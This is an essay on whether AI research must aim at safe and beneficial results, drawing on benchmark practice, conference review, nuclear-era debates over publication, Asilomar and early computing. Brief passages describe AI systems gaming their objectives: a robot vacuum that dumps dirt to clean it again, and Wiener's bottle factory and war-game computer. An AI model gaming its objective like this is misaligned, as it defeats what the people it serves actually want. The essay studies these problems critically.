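# Should AI research have to aim at safe and beneficial results?

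## What it means for a research field to owe safety and benefit

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study and construction of computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Some researchers in the field hold that its own goals include an obligation to produce safe and beneficial results. On their view, a system that works as designed but harms people is a failed piece of AI research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares such a system to a bridge that falls down. Others hold that researchers owe the world sound findings and working methods, and that preventing harm is the job of ethics committees, companies, courts and parliaments.

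The disagreement has lasted partly because AI research long proceeded without regard to how people would use it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) write in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the field had until then focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". Such dual-use techniques can serve helpful or harmful ends, and their inventors seldom control which. A sceptic can ask how anyone could owe an outcome that others decide. By contrast, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that everyone who helps to make very powerful tools has a responsibility to push them in a good direction, and that neutrality is no excuse.

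One branch of the field, AI safety, already exists to prevent harm; *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects definitions to that effect from researchers and institutes. The dispute is about all other AI researchers, such as those who work on face recognition.

### How machine learning measures success

Suppose a university group writes a paper on a face recognition system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Like most current AI, the system is built with machine learning. The group gives a program many photographs labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for comparing faces. Researchers call the trained program a model.

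To find out how good the model is, the group runs it on a benchmark, a fixed test on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem (same person or not?), a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The score is usually an average. Let f be the model, xᵢ the i-th pair of photographs and yᵢ the right answer, and let ℓ equal 1 when the model errs and 0 when it does not. With n pairs in the evaluation set,

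error(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the set has 10,000 pairs, and the best earlier model got 300 wrong while the new one gets 200 wrong, the error rate has fallen from 3% to 2% and the group now holds the "state of the art".

If the evaluation pairs are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population and numerous enough, the model should err on about 2% of new pairs from that population. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any broader inference needs further assumptions, with evidence for each. Concluding that the model will help the police arrest the right person, or that it will do no harm, is a much broader inference.

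Machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the "iron rule," a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concedes most of the familiar complaints about benchmarks but still credits competition on leaderboards with most of the field's progress.

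The group sends its paper to a conference, because machine learning researchers publish their results mainly at conferences. Three of the largest are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). About three researchers review each paper, and an area chair weighs their scores. In 2025 the main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, about a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2026 it received 30,709, more than three times the 2021 figure, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper about an experiment in ICML's peer review, reports that ICML had 26,600 valid submissions in 2026.

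### Four claims about one paper

People who say that AI research must be safe and beneficial may be making any of four claims, which lead to different verdicts on whether the face recognition paper is good.

Safety as a goal of the field is the view that a result which is not safe and beneficial fails by the field's own standard of success. A reviewer who holds this view must consider not only the fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, but also who will run the model and on whose faces, whether the remaining errors fall mostly on one group of people, and whether anybody will be better off. If the most likely user is a police force that wants to identify peaceful demonstrators, this reviewer judges the paper to be worse machine learning, just as a mathematician marks down a paper with a gap in the proof.

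Treating safety as a limit on research does not change what counts as success. The field still pursues knowledge or performance, but ethics, law or review rules out certain ways of doing so. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook lists such limits. Authors who create a dataset from real people should ask for consent or explain why they could not. They should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it, and nobody should use surveillance to predict race or sexuality, or to endanger anyone's well-being. A reviewer who treats safety as a limit checks the paper against this list. If the subjects consented and the dataset has not been withdrawn, the paper passes and its gain in accuracy counts in full. The reviewer considers the demonstrators only if he or she is prepared to attribute that use to the paper.

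People have personal duties whatever the goals of their field. Douglas (2003), in *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, distinguishes the responsibilities that come with being a scientist from the general ones that everybody has, and holds that being a scientist doesn't exempt anyone from the general ones. On this view, co-authors can differ in whether they acted wrongly. For example, a professor may have read the sponsor's plan to track demonstrators and carried on, while the doctoral student had no way of knowing about it. The professor has then done something wrong and the student has not, but this doesn't make their paper better or worse.

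Under outside regulation, a public authority decides what people may build, sell or use, and researchers owe obedience to its rules. Those rules may not cover research at all. The European Union's AI Act, in the text as amended in July 2026 and reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A neighbouring paragraph, which appears in an earlier marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. These provisions leave the university paper outside the Act, which becomes relevant once a company sells a camera system built on the paper's method.

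A person can accept all of these claims or only some of them. For example, a researcher may want strict laws, obey every conference rule and turn down a bad sponsor, but still think that lower error is enough to make a paper good machine learning, and so deny that safety is a goal of the field.

### Safe is less than beneficial

A research output is safe if it does not cause serious harm in its foreseeable uses. It is beneficial if it leaves people better off on balance, which is a stronger demand. In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi similarly distinguishes the duty to prevent future harms from the duty to bring about positive changes. He observes that codes of research integrity and ethics committees deal mainly with harm, whereas under newer science policies, scientists are also expected to work towards socially desirable ends.

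Research can be harmless and still have almost no benefit. Current methods correctly read about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old benchmark. A method that reached 99.88% would be safe by any standard but would help hardly anyone.

For face recognition, safety depends heavily on the use. If the new model's 2% error rate also holds for photographs of two different people, a phone that compares a stranger's face with its owner's would wrongly unlock about one time in fifty, which is poor but tolerable if there is a passcode too. At the same rate, a police search that compares one photograph with 10,000 strangers would return about 200 innocent people. The earlier model, at 3%, would have returned 300, so each search has become less dangerous. But the better score may also persuade more police forces to start searching, and the benchmark doesn't measure that. Even if the model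 does more good than harm overall, for instance by finding lost children, some of those 200 people may suffer badly, so anyone who requires results to be both safe and beneficial has to check both.

Benefit is also harder to define. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, told Conn that the word means different things to different people and that one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word because researchers who use it have to name the people who gain. Russell and colleagues explain that engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets a formal requirement, but cannot prove that the requirement matches what people want, since no one has a formal definition of "beneficial". In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans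 up the same dirt again.

### One paper and a whole research programme

A paper that lowers the error rate of face recognition by one point on one benchmark does not by itself put a camera on any street corner. But it belongs to a research programme, a sustained line of work that shares problems, methods and a measure of progress. Twenty years of such small gains could turn a laboratory demonstration into a system that a city runs on every camera it owns. Each paper might satisfy a duty that concerns only what that paper does, even if a duty that concerns where the programme leads might count against the whole series. Conversely, a paper on how to fool face recognition looks harmful when read alone, but it may be part of a programme that makes such systems more secure.

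It is unclear who would owe the larger duty. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images of things such as frogs and trucks, and few of their authors can have had much say in the direction of image recognition. Philosophers usually hold an agent responsible only if the agent knows what it is doing, is free to do otherwise and intends the act. Politi reviews the debate over whether groups can meet these conditions. Sceptics argue that a group has no mind and therefore no intentions. Among those who accept group responsibility, some require only that the members share an aim and know that they share it. Stricter accounts require a group decision procedure whose results do not reduce to a tally of the members' preferences.

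NeurIPS plausibly has such a procedure, since it has chairs and written rules, but machine learning as a whole does not. So on the stricter accounts, what "the field" owes has to mean what its conferences, societies and funders owe. The philosopher Janet Kourany, whom Politi discusses, compares a scientific community with a trade union, whose members can change little alone but a good deal together. If one group declines to build face recognition for crowds, it just loses a publication, but if the whole community refused, the work could stop or at least slow down.

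### How a norm takes hold in a field

Students learn a field's standard of success from how their teachers and textbooks define the subject, and although no one enforces that definition, it affects which questions occur to them. According to Russell and colleagues, AI had for some twenty years concentrated on agents, systems that perceive and act, and had judged them by a criterion close to rationality in statistics and economics, which is roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. A student with this definition in mind can call the face recognition model a success without wondering what anyone will do with it.

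Professional bodies can enforce their codes with sanctions. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, adopted its code in January 2019, adapting it from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It treats the public good as the primary consideration and includes duties to contribute to human well-being and to avoid harm. It also states that where misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to implement the system. The code therefore contains much of what safety as a goal would require, but as a personal duty, and AAAI can suspend or expel only its own members. An article on the ACM code in Communications of the ACM combines a goal with a limit when it describes professionals as promoting good "while working within ethical constraints".

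Peer review affects more researchers, since almost everyone in machine learning needs publications. NeurIPS reviewers in 2026 marked each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. According to the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), significance mostly means that other researchers or practitioners will use the ideas, or that the paper advances knowledge or handles a difficult task better than earlier work. There is no mark for benefit to society, though the significance of "use-inspired" papers can include their effect on a real application. Ethical problems can lower the overall score if authors leave them unaddressed, and a reviewer can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to ethics reviewers for advice. Rejection for a gross violation happens only "in rare situations", according to the 2026 call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). Some conferences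 have also asked authors for an impact statement, a passage on the paper's possible effects on society. In practice NeurIPS treats safety mostly as a limit on research, and the face recognition paper would earn its marks for its lower error, provided its data are in order.

Reviewers apply any standard unreliably, though. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In each year, roughly one in two papers that got past one committee failed with the other.

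Funders can change a field's habits. In the late 1980s, after years of grand promises, the American defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether its money was buying progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how it made benchmarks with shared data and scoring on unseen examples the norm in machine learning. A funder can ask for benefit in the same way. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, which UC Davis' *NSF Update* explains as how the work enhances its field and how it benefits society. The National Science Board (2025) recommended keeping both criteria and exploring a new name for the second, "Societal Benefits".

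A written criterion can carry less weight than its wording suggests. In a survey of NSF staff presented by the National Science Board (2026), 61% gave intellectual merit more weight than broader impacts, and only about a third weighed the two equally. Nearly all found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half found it clear how to assess broader impacts. The content of the broader impacts criterion also changes with politics. UC Davis advised applicants that the NSF had revised it to match the current administration's priorities.

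Whatever reviewers reward also helps researchers get hired. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) describes hiring committees, funders and promotion panels that treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence of a good paper. It also estimates, from a model fitted to the first-round ratings, that the conference would reject one in four of the papers in the top tenth by quality in 2027, up from one in eight in 2023. Committees still count acceptances. The doctoral student on the face recognition paper will soon need a job, and the 2% will help the student get one whether or not the student ever finds out who uses the model.

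## What scientists said they owed society, from 1939 to the 2000s

Nuclear physicists had to decide what they owed the public well over a decade before AI research had a name. Most of the arguments people now use about AI come from the physicists' answers and the philosophy that developed around them.

### Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, worried about the misuse of nuclear energy before anyone knew how to release it. In 1933 he wondered whether a particle striking an atomic nucleus could make it release two more particles, which would strike two more nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two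 other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science.

News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, whereas Szilard wanted to assume that one would happen and take precautions. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, which could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi still held that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard's friends then won over physicists in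 Britain and Washington. Under their scheme, physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would hold the papers until it was clear that printing them could do no harm.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. It had already published that fission releases neutrons, and in April Joliot cabled that he would publish the rest. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. His team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first.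 Its next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A year later American physicists did manage to censor themselves. The government had left the decision to them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon would not work, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By that summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded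 journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which held back the sensitive ones.

The withheld papers were dangerous because they were correct, and nobody involved thought they were bad physics. Szilard wanted to limit publication. He saw that going without publications would be a sacrifice for physicists who had not yet made a name, so he suggested extra salary for them. He also found that the limit achieved little until nearly everybody kept to it.

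### Wiener and Bridgman in 1947

After Hiroshima the question moved from secrecy to blame. A research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the military during the war. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so may have the gravest consequences. Scientists therefore have to consider who is asking and why, he argued. This request was plainly for work on guided missiles, which Wiener thought could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately (an exaggeration, since missiles can also shoot down bombers), and he did not want to take part in that.

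Wiener, who later also warned about automation, admitted that his correspondent could get the paper elsewhere and that the refusal was a formal protest. He hoped it would make other scientists face the question, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he also opposed official secrecy. He thought that continuing wartime restrictions in peacetime would make scientists wholly irresponsible, and he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

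Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had won the Nobel Prize in 1946, took the opposite side in his essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947). He had already told a Harvard audience that responsibility for the bomb fell on the government and people who had called for it, according to the campus report *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). In the essay, he argues that such a duty would be unfair because society does not make other workers answer for everything that happens to their products. For example, nobody expects a steelworker to find out whether the steel ends up in a bridge or a tank. He also argues that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so a duty to look after the consequences would be a serious handicap for scientists.

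The philosopher Heather Douglas has pointed out that Bridgman's argument about the harm done by restrictions can mean two things. He may have meant that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, or only that it is valuable enough for the restrictions to do more harm than good. Douglas rejects the first claim because, if it were true, parents would hand over their children to scientists who wanted to test chemicals on them. The second claim depends on the facts of each case. Waiting a few months to publish a neutron count does very little harm to physics compared with the harm a bomb in the wrong hands would do to everybody.

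J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, gave a lecture the same year that people remember for the remark that physicists "have known sin". Yet his view in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948) is close to Bridgman's. He said a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity and vigor of his science, because nobody can tell what research will eventually do for people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. That is a good argument about the study of cosmic rays but a poor one about Wiener's paper, since the man who asked for the paper had explained what it was for. Bridgman himself observed in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* (1957) that the lag between discovery and application was shrinking, which makes it harder for scientists to plead ignorance.

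Bridgman had also worked on the bomb. He measured how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure, and Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, concludes that such experiments contributed directly to the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Jalloh sees no contradiction. On his reading, Bridgman objected to duties that others impose on scientists, but not to causes they take up voluntarily, as he did in 1955 when he signed the Russell-Einstein manifesto against nuclear war. Inside science, on this reading, the only values that count are those of the scientific project itself, above all intellectual integrity. Bridgman held this view so strongly that, before the bomb tests at Bikini in 1946, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe that he worried more about a public reaction against science than about the chance of blowing up the ocean, which would not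 much affect "a world of dead men".

So the two men agreed more than their titles suggest. Both distrusted official control and left the decision to the individual. They disagreed about whether a scientist who sends off the missile paper has done anything wrong, but even Wiener did not say that using the paper for missiles would make it worse mathematics.

### Planned science and free science

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a communist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that scientists should work with governments to direct research towards public needs, though he did not think that officials could plan every experiment. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) describes his anger that minds and machines lay idle in Britain while the Soviet Union did so much with so little. Bernal's position implies that a field told to aim at benefit will produce more of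 it, because talented researchers will move from minor puzzles to problems that matter to people.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist in Manchester, predicted the reverse. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* traces his opposition back to Bernal's book and a 1935 journey through the Soviet Union. With the Oxford zoologist John Baker, Polanyi helped set up the Society for Freedom in Science, whose members had to sign five propositions. According to the society's pamphlet (1953), one holds that scientific knowledge has a primary value of its own, and another that science can flourish, and so bring society the greatest practical benefits, only where research is free. People who do not care about knowledge for its own sake can still accept the latter, because it makes a factual claim, that a field ordered to be useful will become less useful.

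Polanyi later explained why in his essay *The Republic of Science* (1962). He described a group of people putting together a large jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can see when somebody else's piece makes room for his own. A supervisor who gave out the pieces in advance would only slow them down. He argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results and choosing the next problem that suits their skills, and that no planner knows as much as they do together.

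The society's main evidence was the fate of Soviet genetics, which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko destroyed with politicians' backing. This is strong evidence against letting politicians decide which findings are true, but much weaker evidence against letting the public choose which problems scientists study. A ministry that asks for hardier wheat, and then accepts whatever geneticists discover about wheat, isn't doing what the Soviet authorities did. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, suggests that a directed effort can reach its target quickly, though Oppenheimer noted that the decisive physics came "straight out of our laboratories and our journals". Bernal could have cited the project's speed, and Polanyi the origins of its physics. Even the society accepted in its propositions that some problems need controlled teamwork.

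The two views lead to opposite advice for machine learning. If a conference started grading face recognition papers on their benefit to society, Bernal would expect researchers to stop trying to raise benchmark scores by another point and work on something people need, while Polanyi would expect them to leave the problems they are best at for ones that sound good to reviewers.

In the United States, policy after the war mostly matched what Polanyi wanted. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that the public pay for basic research, that scientists choose the projects, and that industry, medicine and the armed forces later put the results to use. Under this plan, benefit justifies the budget as a whole, but no single project has to aim at it. By 1953 Polanyi's society had 224 members, less than half its peak, and the society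 guessed in its pamphlet that many had left because they felt its work was done.

### Values in the judging of evidence

Bush's arrangement kept moral questions out of the choice of basic research. Philosophers of science developed a narrower doctrine, the value-free ideal, under which moral and social values may guide the choice of topics but not the assessment of evidence. A researcher may choose to study cancer out of compassion, but compassion must not affect their conclusion about whether a drug works.

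In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Anyone would demand far better evidence about the drug, for moral reasons. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

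A little algebra shows how the stakes set the standard of evidence. Suppose that acting on a claim gains b if the claim is true and costs c if it is false, while doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If the claim has probability p, the expected value of acting is

p·b − (1 − p)·c.

This is greater than zero when p·b + p·c > c, which means

p > c/(b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so it makes sense to act on any claim that is more likely true than false. With b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 9/10. A probability of 0.7, based on the same evidence, is enough to act on in the first case but far too low in the second.

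The formula also fits the quarrel of 1939. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Publishing as usual meant acting on the claim that there would be no chain reaction, which was 90% likely on Fermi's figure. Under the formula, 90% is just enough to justify publishing if a mistake would do nine times as much harm as openness would do good. Anyone who thought a German bomb would do more harm than that had reason to keep quiet, even if they accepted Fermi's physics.

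Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He added that a scientist could not set the right threshold anyway, because different people use the same finding for different purposes. If a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, a mistake is more serious when the doses are for children than when they are for animals. On this view, the scientist determines p, and the doctor or minister determines b and c.

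Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 must already accept that 0.9 is the right figure, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in something involves accepting a further hypothesis about it, and he seems to be right on that narrow point. Douglas's objection is harder to answer. Researchers make choices during a study, when they fine-tune a method or decide how to classify an unclear observation, and those choices may not appear in the published report. A pathologist who must call a doubtful rat tumor malignant or benign makes one kind of error more likely and the other less likely before anyone calculates a probability.

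Elliott reports in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers of science now reject the ideal. Brown describes a near consensus against it among specialists in *For Values in Science*, but notes that new defences keep appearing. Jalloh's reading of Bridgman is one of these defences.

Inductive risk, though, is a limited argument about what a field owes, because it concerns the harm that comes from being wrong. Joliot's finding that fission releases neutrons was right, and the harm physicists feared from it depended on its being right. A face recognition model that identifies the correct demonstrator every time can also do harm because it is accurate. Rudner's argument gives a reviewer reason to ask for more evidence before accepting a claim about the model's accuracy, but not to count a true claim as a failure.

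### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows their colleagues complied.

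About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned these recommendations into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared.

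The biologists of 1974 had advantages that Szilard lacked when he wrote to Joliot. They knew that c in the formula might be very large but had hardly any idea of p, and a pause gave them time to find out. The pause disrupted little research, since it lasted months, concerned a small community and left most of biology alone. Once the NIH made its grants conditional on the guidelines, nobody could gain much by breaking them.

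Critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organizers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, the subjects on which biologists had no special authority. People who lived near the laboratories had no vote. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let them go ahead with some added safeguards, which suggests that lay people could have taken part much earlier without seriously harming the research.

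Asilomar shows that a field can restrain itself, at least for a while, but the field adopted only a set of limits. In 1974, biologists asked one another not to put toxin genes into bacteria, even though a well-run experiment of that kind would have been good biology by every standard they used.

### From a duty of care to a duty of benefit

Douglas cites Asilomar as a case of scientists living up to their ordinary responsibilities. She starts from a distinction that applies to everyone, between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is creating one without noticing when you should have. In either case, people can be to blame for damage they didn't intend. Somebody who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if they know the fire may spread, and negligent if they never think about the neighbors.

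Some jobs excuse people from ordinary duties. A defense lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system relies on police and prosecutors to uncover them. Douglas finds no comparable arrangement in science, where often only the people doing an experiment know enough to see what could go wrong. Before the first test of the plutonium bomb, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe worked out that it could not. If scientists want to hand over the job of looking for such dangers, outsiders will need access to every stage of their research and the authority to change it. Scientists would then lose the freedom Bridgman was defending.

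This answers Bridgman well, and it largely answers Oppenheimer too, because negligence covers only what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Douglas thinks it is fairly easy to establish what a scientist should have foreseen, since scientists constantly discuss the implications of each other's work. She does not expect many prohibitions to follow, because knowledge is itself a good that people must weigh against the risks, and there are usually milder ways to reduce a danger than forbidding the research.

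However, the duty of care does not require research to be beneficial. Douglas compares scientists with drivers, who must take care whatever their destination, and a driver can be careful on a trip that has no purpose. A researcher whose method correctly reads one more handwritten digit in ten thousand endangers nobody and so has met the duty. The argument also does not make safety part of the field's standard of success. Douglas takes the primary goal of science to be knowledge, so on her account a reckless experiment can still be excellent science.

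Moving from a duty of care to a duty to benefit society requires a further premise about what research is for. Philip Kitcher offers one in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He proposes that science is "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions that an ideal group of deliberators, representing the different outlooks in a society, would choose. The deliberators learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another's needs, and revise their wishes accordingly. They then decide how to divide the money, which methods are morally unacceptable, and how to use the results. Kitcher meant this as a standard for judging a society's actual research agenda. He did not suggest convening such a group, or putting research to a vote of people who knew nothing about it.

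By that standard, a harmless research programme can still be a bad one if informed people would rather have spent the money and talent on something else. This is much closer to making safety a goal of the field than anything in Douglas, but it has two weaknesses for that purpose. First, no one can observe what ideal deliberators would choose, so supporters and opponents of a face recognition programme can both claim their backing. Second, the standard applies to the agenda as a whole, so under Kitcher's argument, a reviewer need not reject a sound paper from a programme that nobody should have funded. Anyone who believes, like Polanyi's society, that knowledge has independent value will also want some money to go to questions the deliberators would skip.

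Scientific organizations have since begun to state outright that they expect scientists to benefit humanity, as Douglas (2021) describes in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*. In *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2020), the International Science Council says that scientists and policy-makers after the Second World War saw freedom and responsibility as directly in conflict, but stresses that each depends on the other. Individual scientists may still get no guidance on whether to put usefulness or knowledge first, so Politi wants research groups to carry both duties collectively and divide them among their members. A mathematician could then work with no application in mind, provided that somebody else in the group is looking for one.

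## How computing took up the question, 1947 to 2009

In 1947 Norbert Wiener refused to send one of his papers to a missile engineer because he was worried about what other people would do with his mathematics. By December 1959, when he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, he was also worried that a machine might ruin its owners by doing exactly what they had told it to do.

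### The bottle factory

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew many of his examples from checkers. A simple checkers program gives each possible move a score and plays the move with the highest one. Suppose f₁ is how many pieces ahead the program would be after a move, and f₂ is how freely its pieces could then move. The score is

w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each factor counts. In the simplest programs the programmer chooses the weights once and for all. A learning program goes back over past games and looks for the weights that best fit the wins as opposed to the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. Those people knew which factors the program considered, but not which weights it would settle on, so its tactics could surprise them.

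Wiener inferred that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has finished, so they may not know when to switch it off. He argued that if nobody can correct the machine halfway, its makers had better be sure from the start that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A computer in charge of a nuclear arsenal would be far worse. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the computer may destroy the country while winning by those rules.

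The factory is a success by the measure its owner chose, so Wiener's warning applies to anyone who works to improve a measure, including nearly everyone in machine learning. He extended the warning to science, which develops so slowly that each scientist sees only a small part of the process. A scientist who believes that science serves human ends has to keep checking that it does. Wiener wrote that incomplete knowledge may be better than none, but that this does not mean people should rush to use every new power.

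Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (reprinted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied.

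Samuel was right about his own program. It found its own weights, but he had given it the goal of winning. But the bottle factory has no will either, and its "intention" to make bottles is entirely the owner's. Samuel's argument answers the fear that machines will rebel. Wiener had invited that argument by citing the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind, but his best examples were of machines that obey.

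Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that the fears were largely unjustified. This was a fair summary of the first twenty years, but those years were weak evidence against Wiener because hardly anyone had yet put a learning machine in charge of anything important.

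### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and research that should not be done

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's words into a question. A remark about a mother, for example, might prompt a request to hear more about the family. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, Weizenbaum thought of ELIZA as a gimmick and was dismayed that people felt understood and that some colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everybody. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was among those working on such therapy. His project had moved into the Stanford laboratory of John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*.

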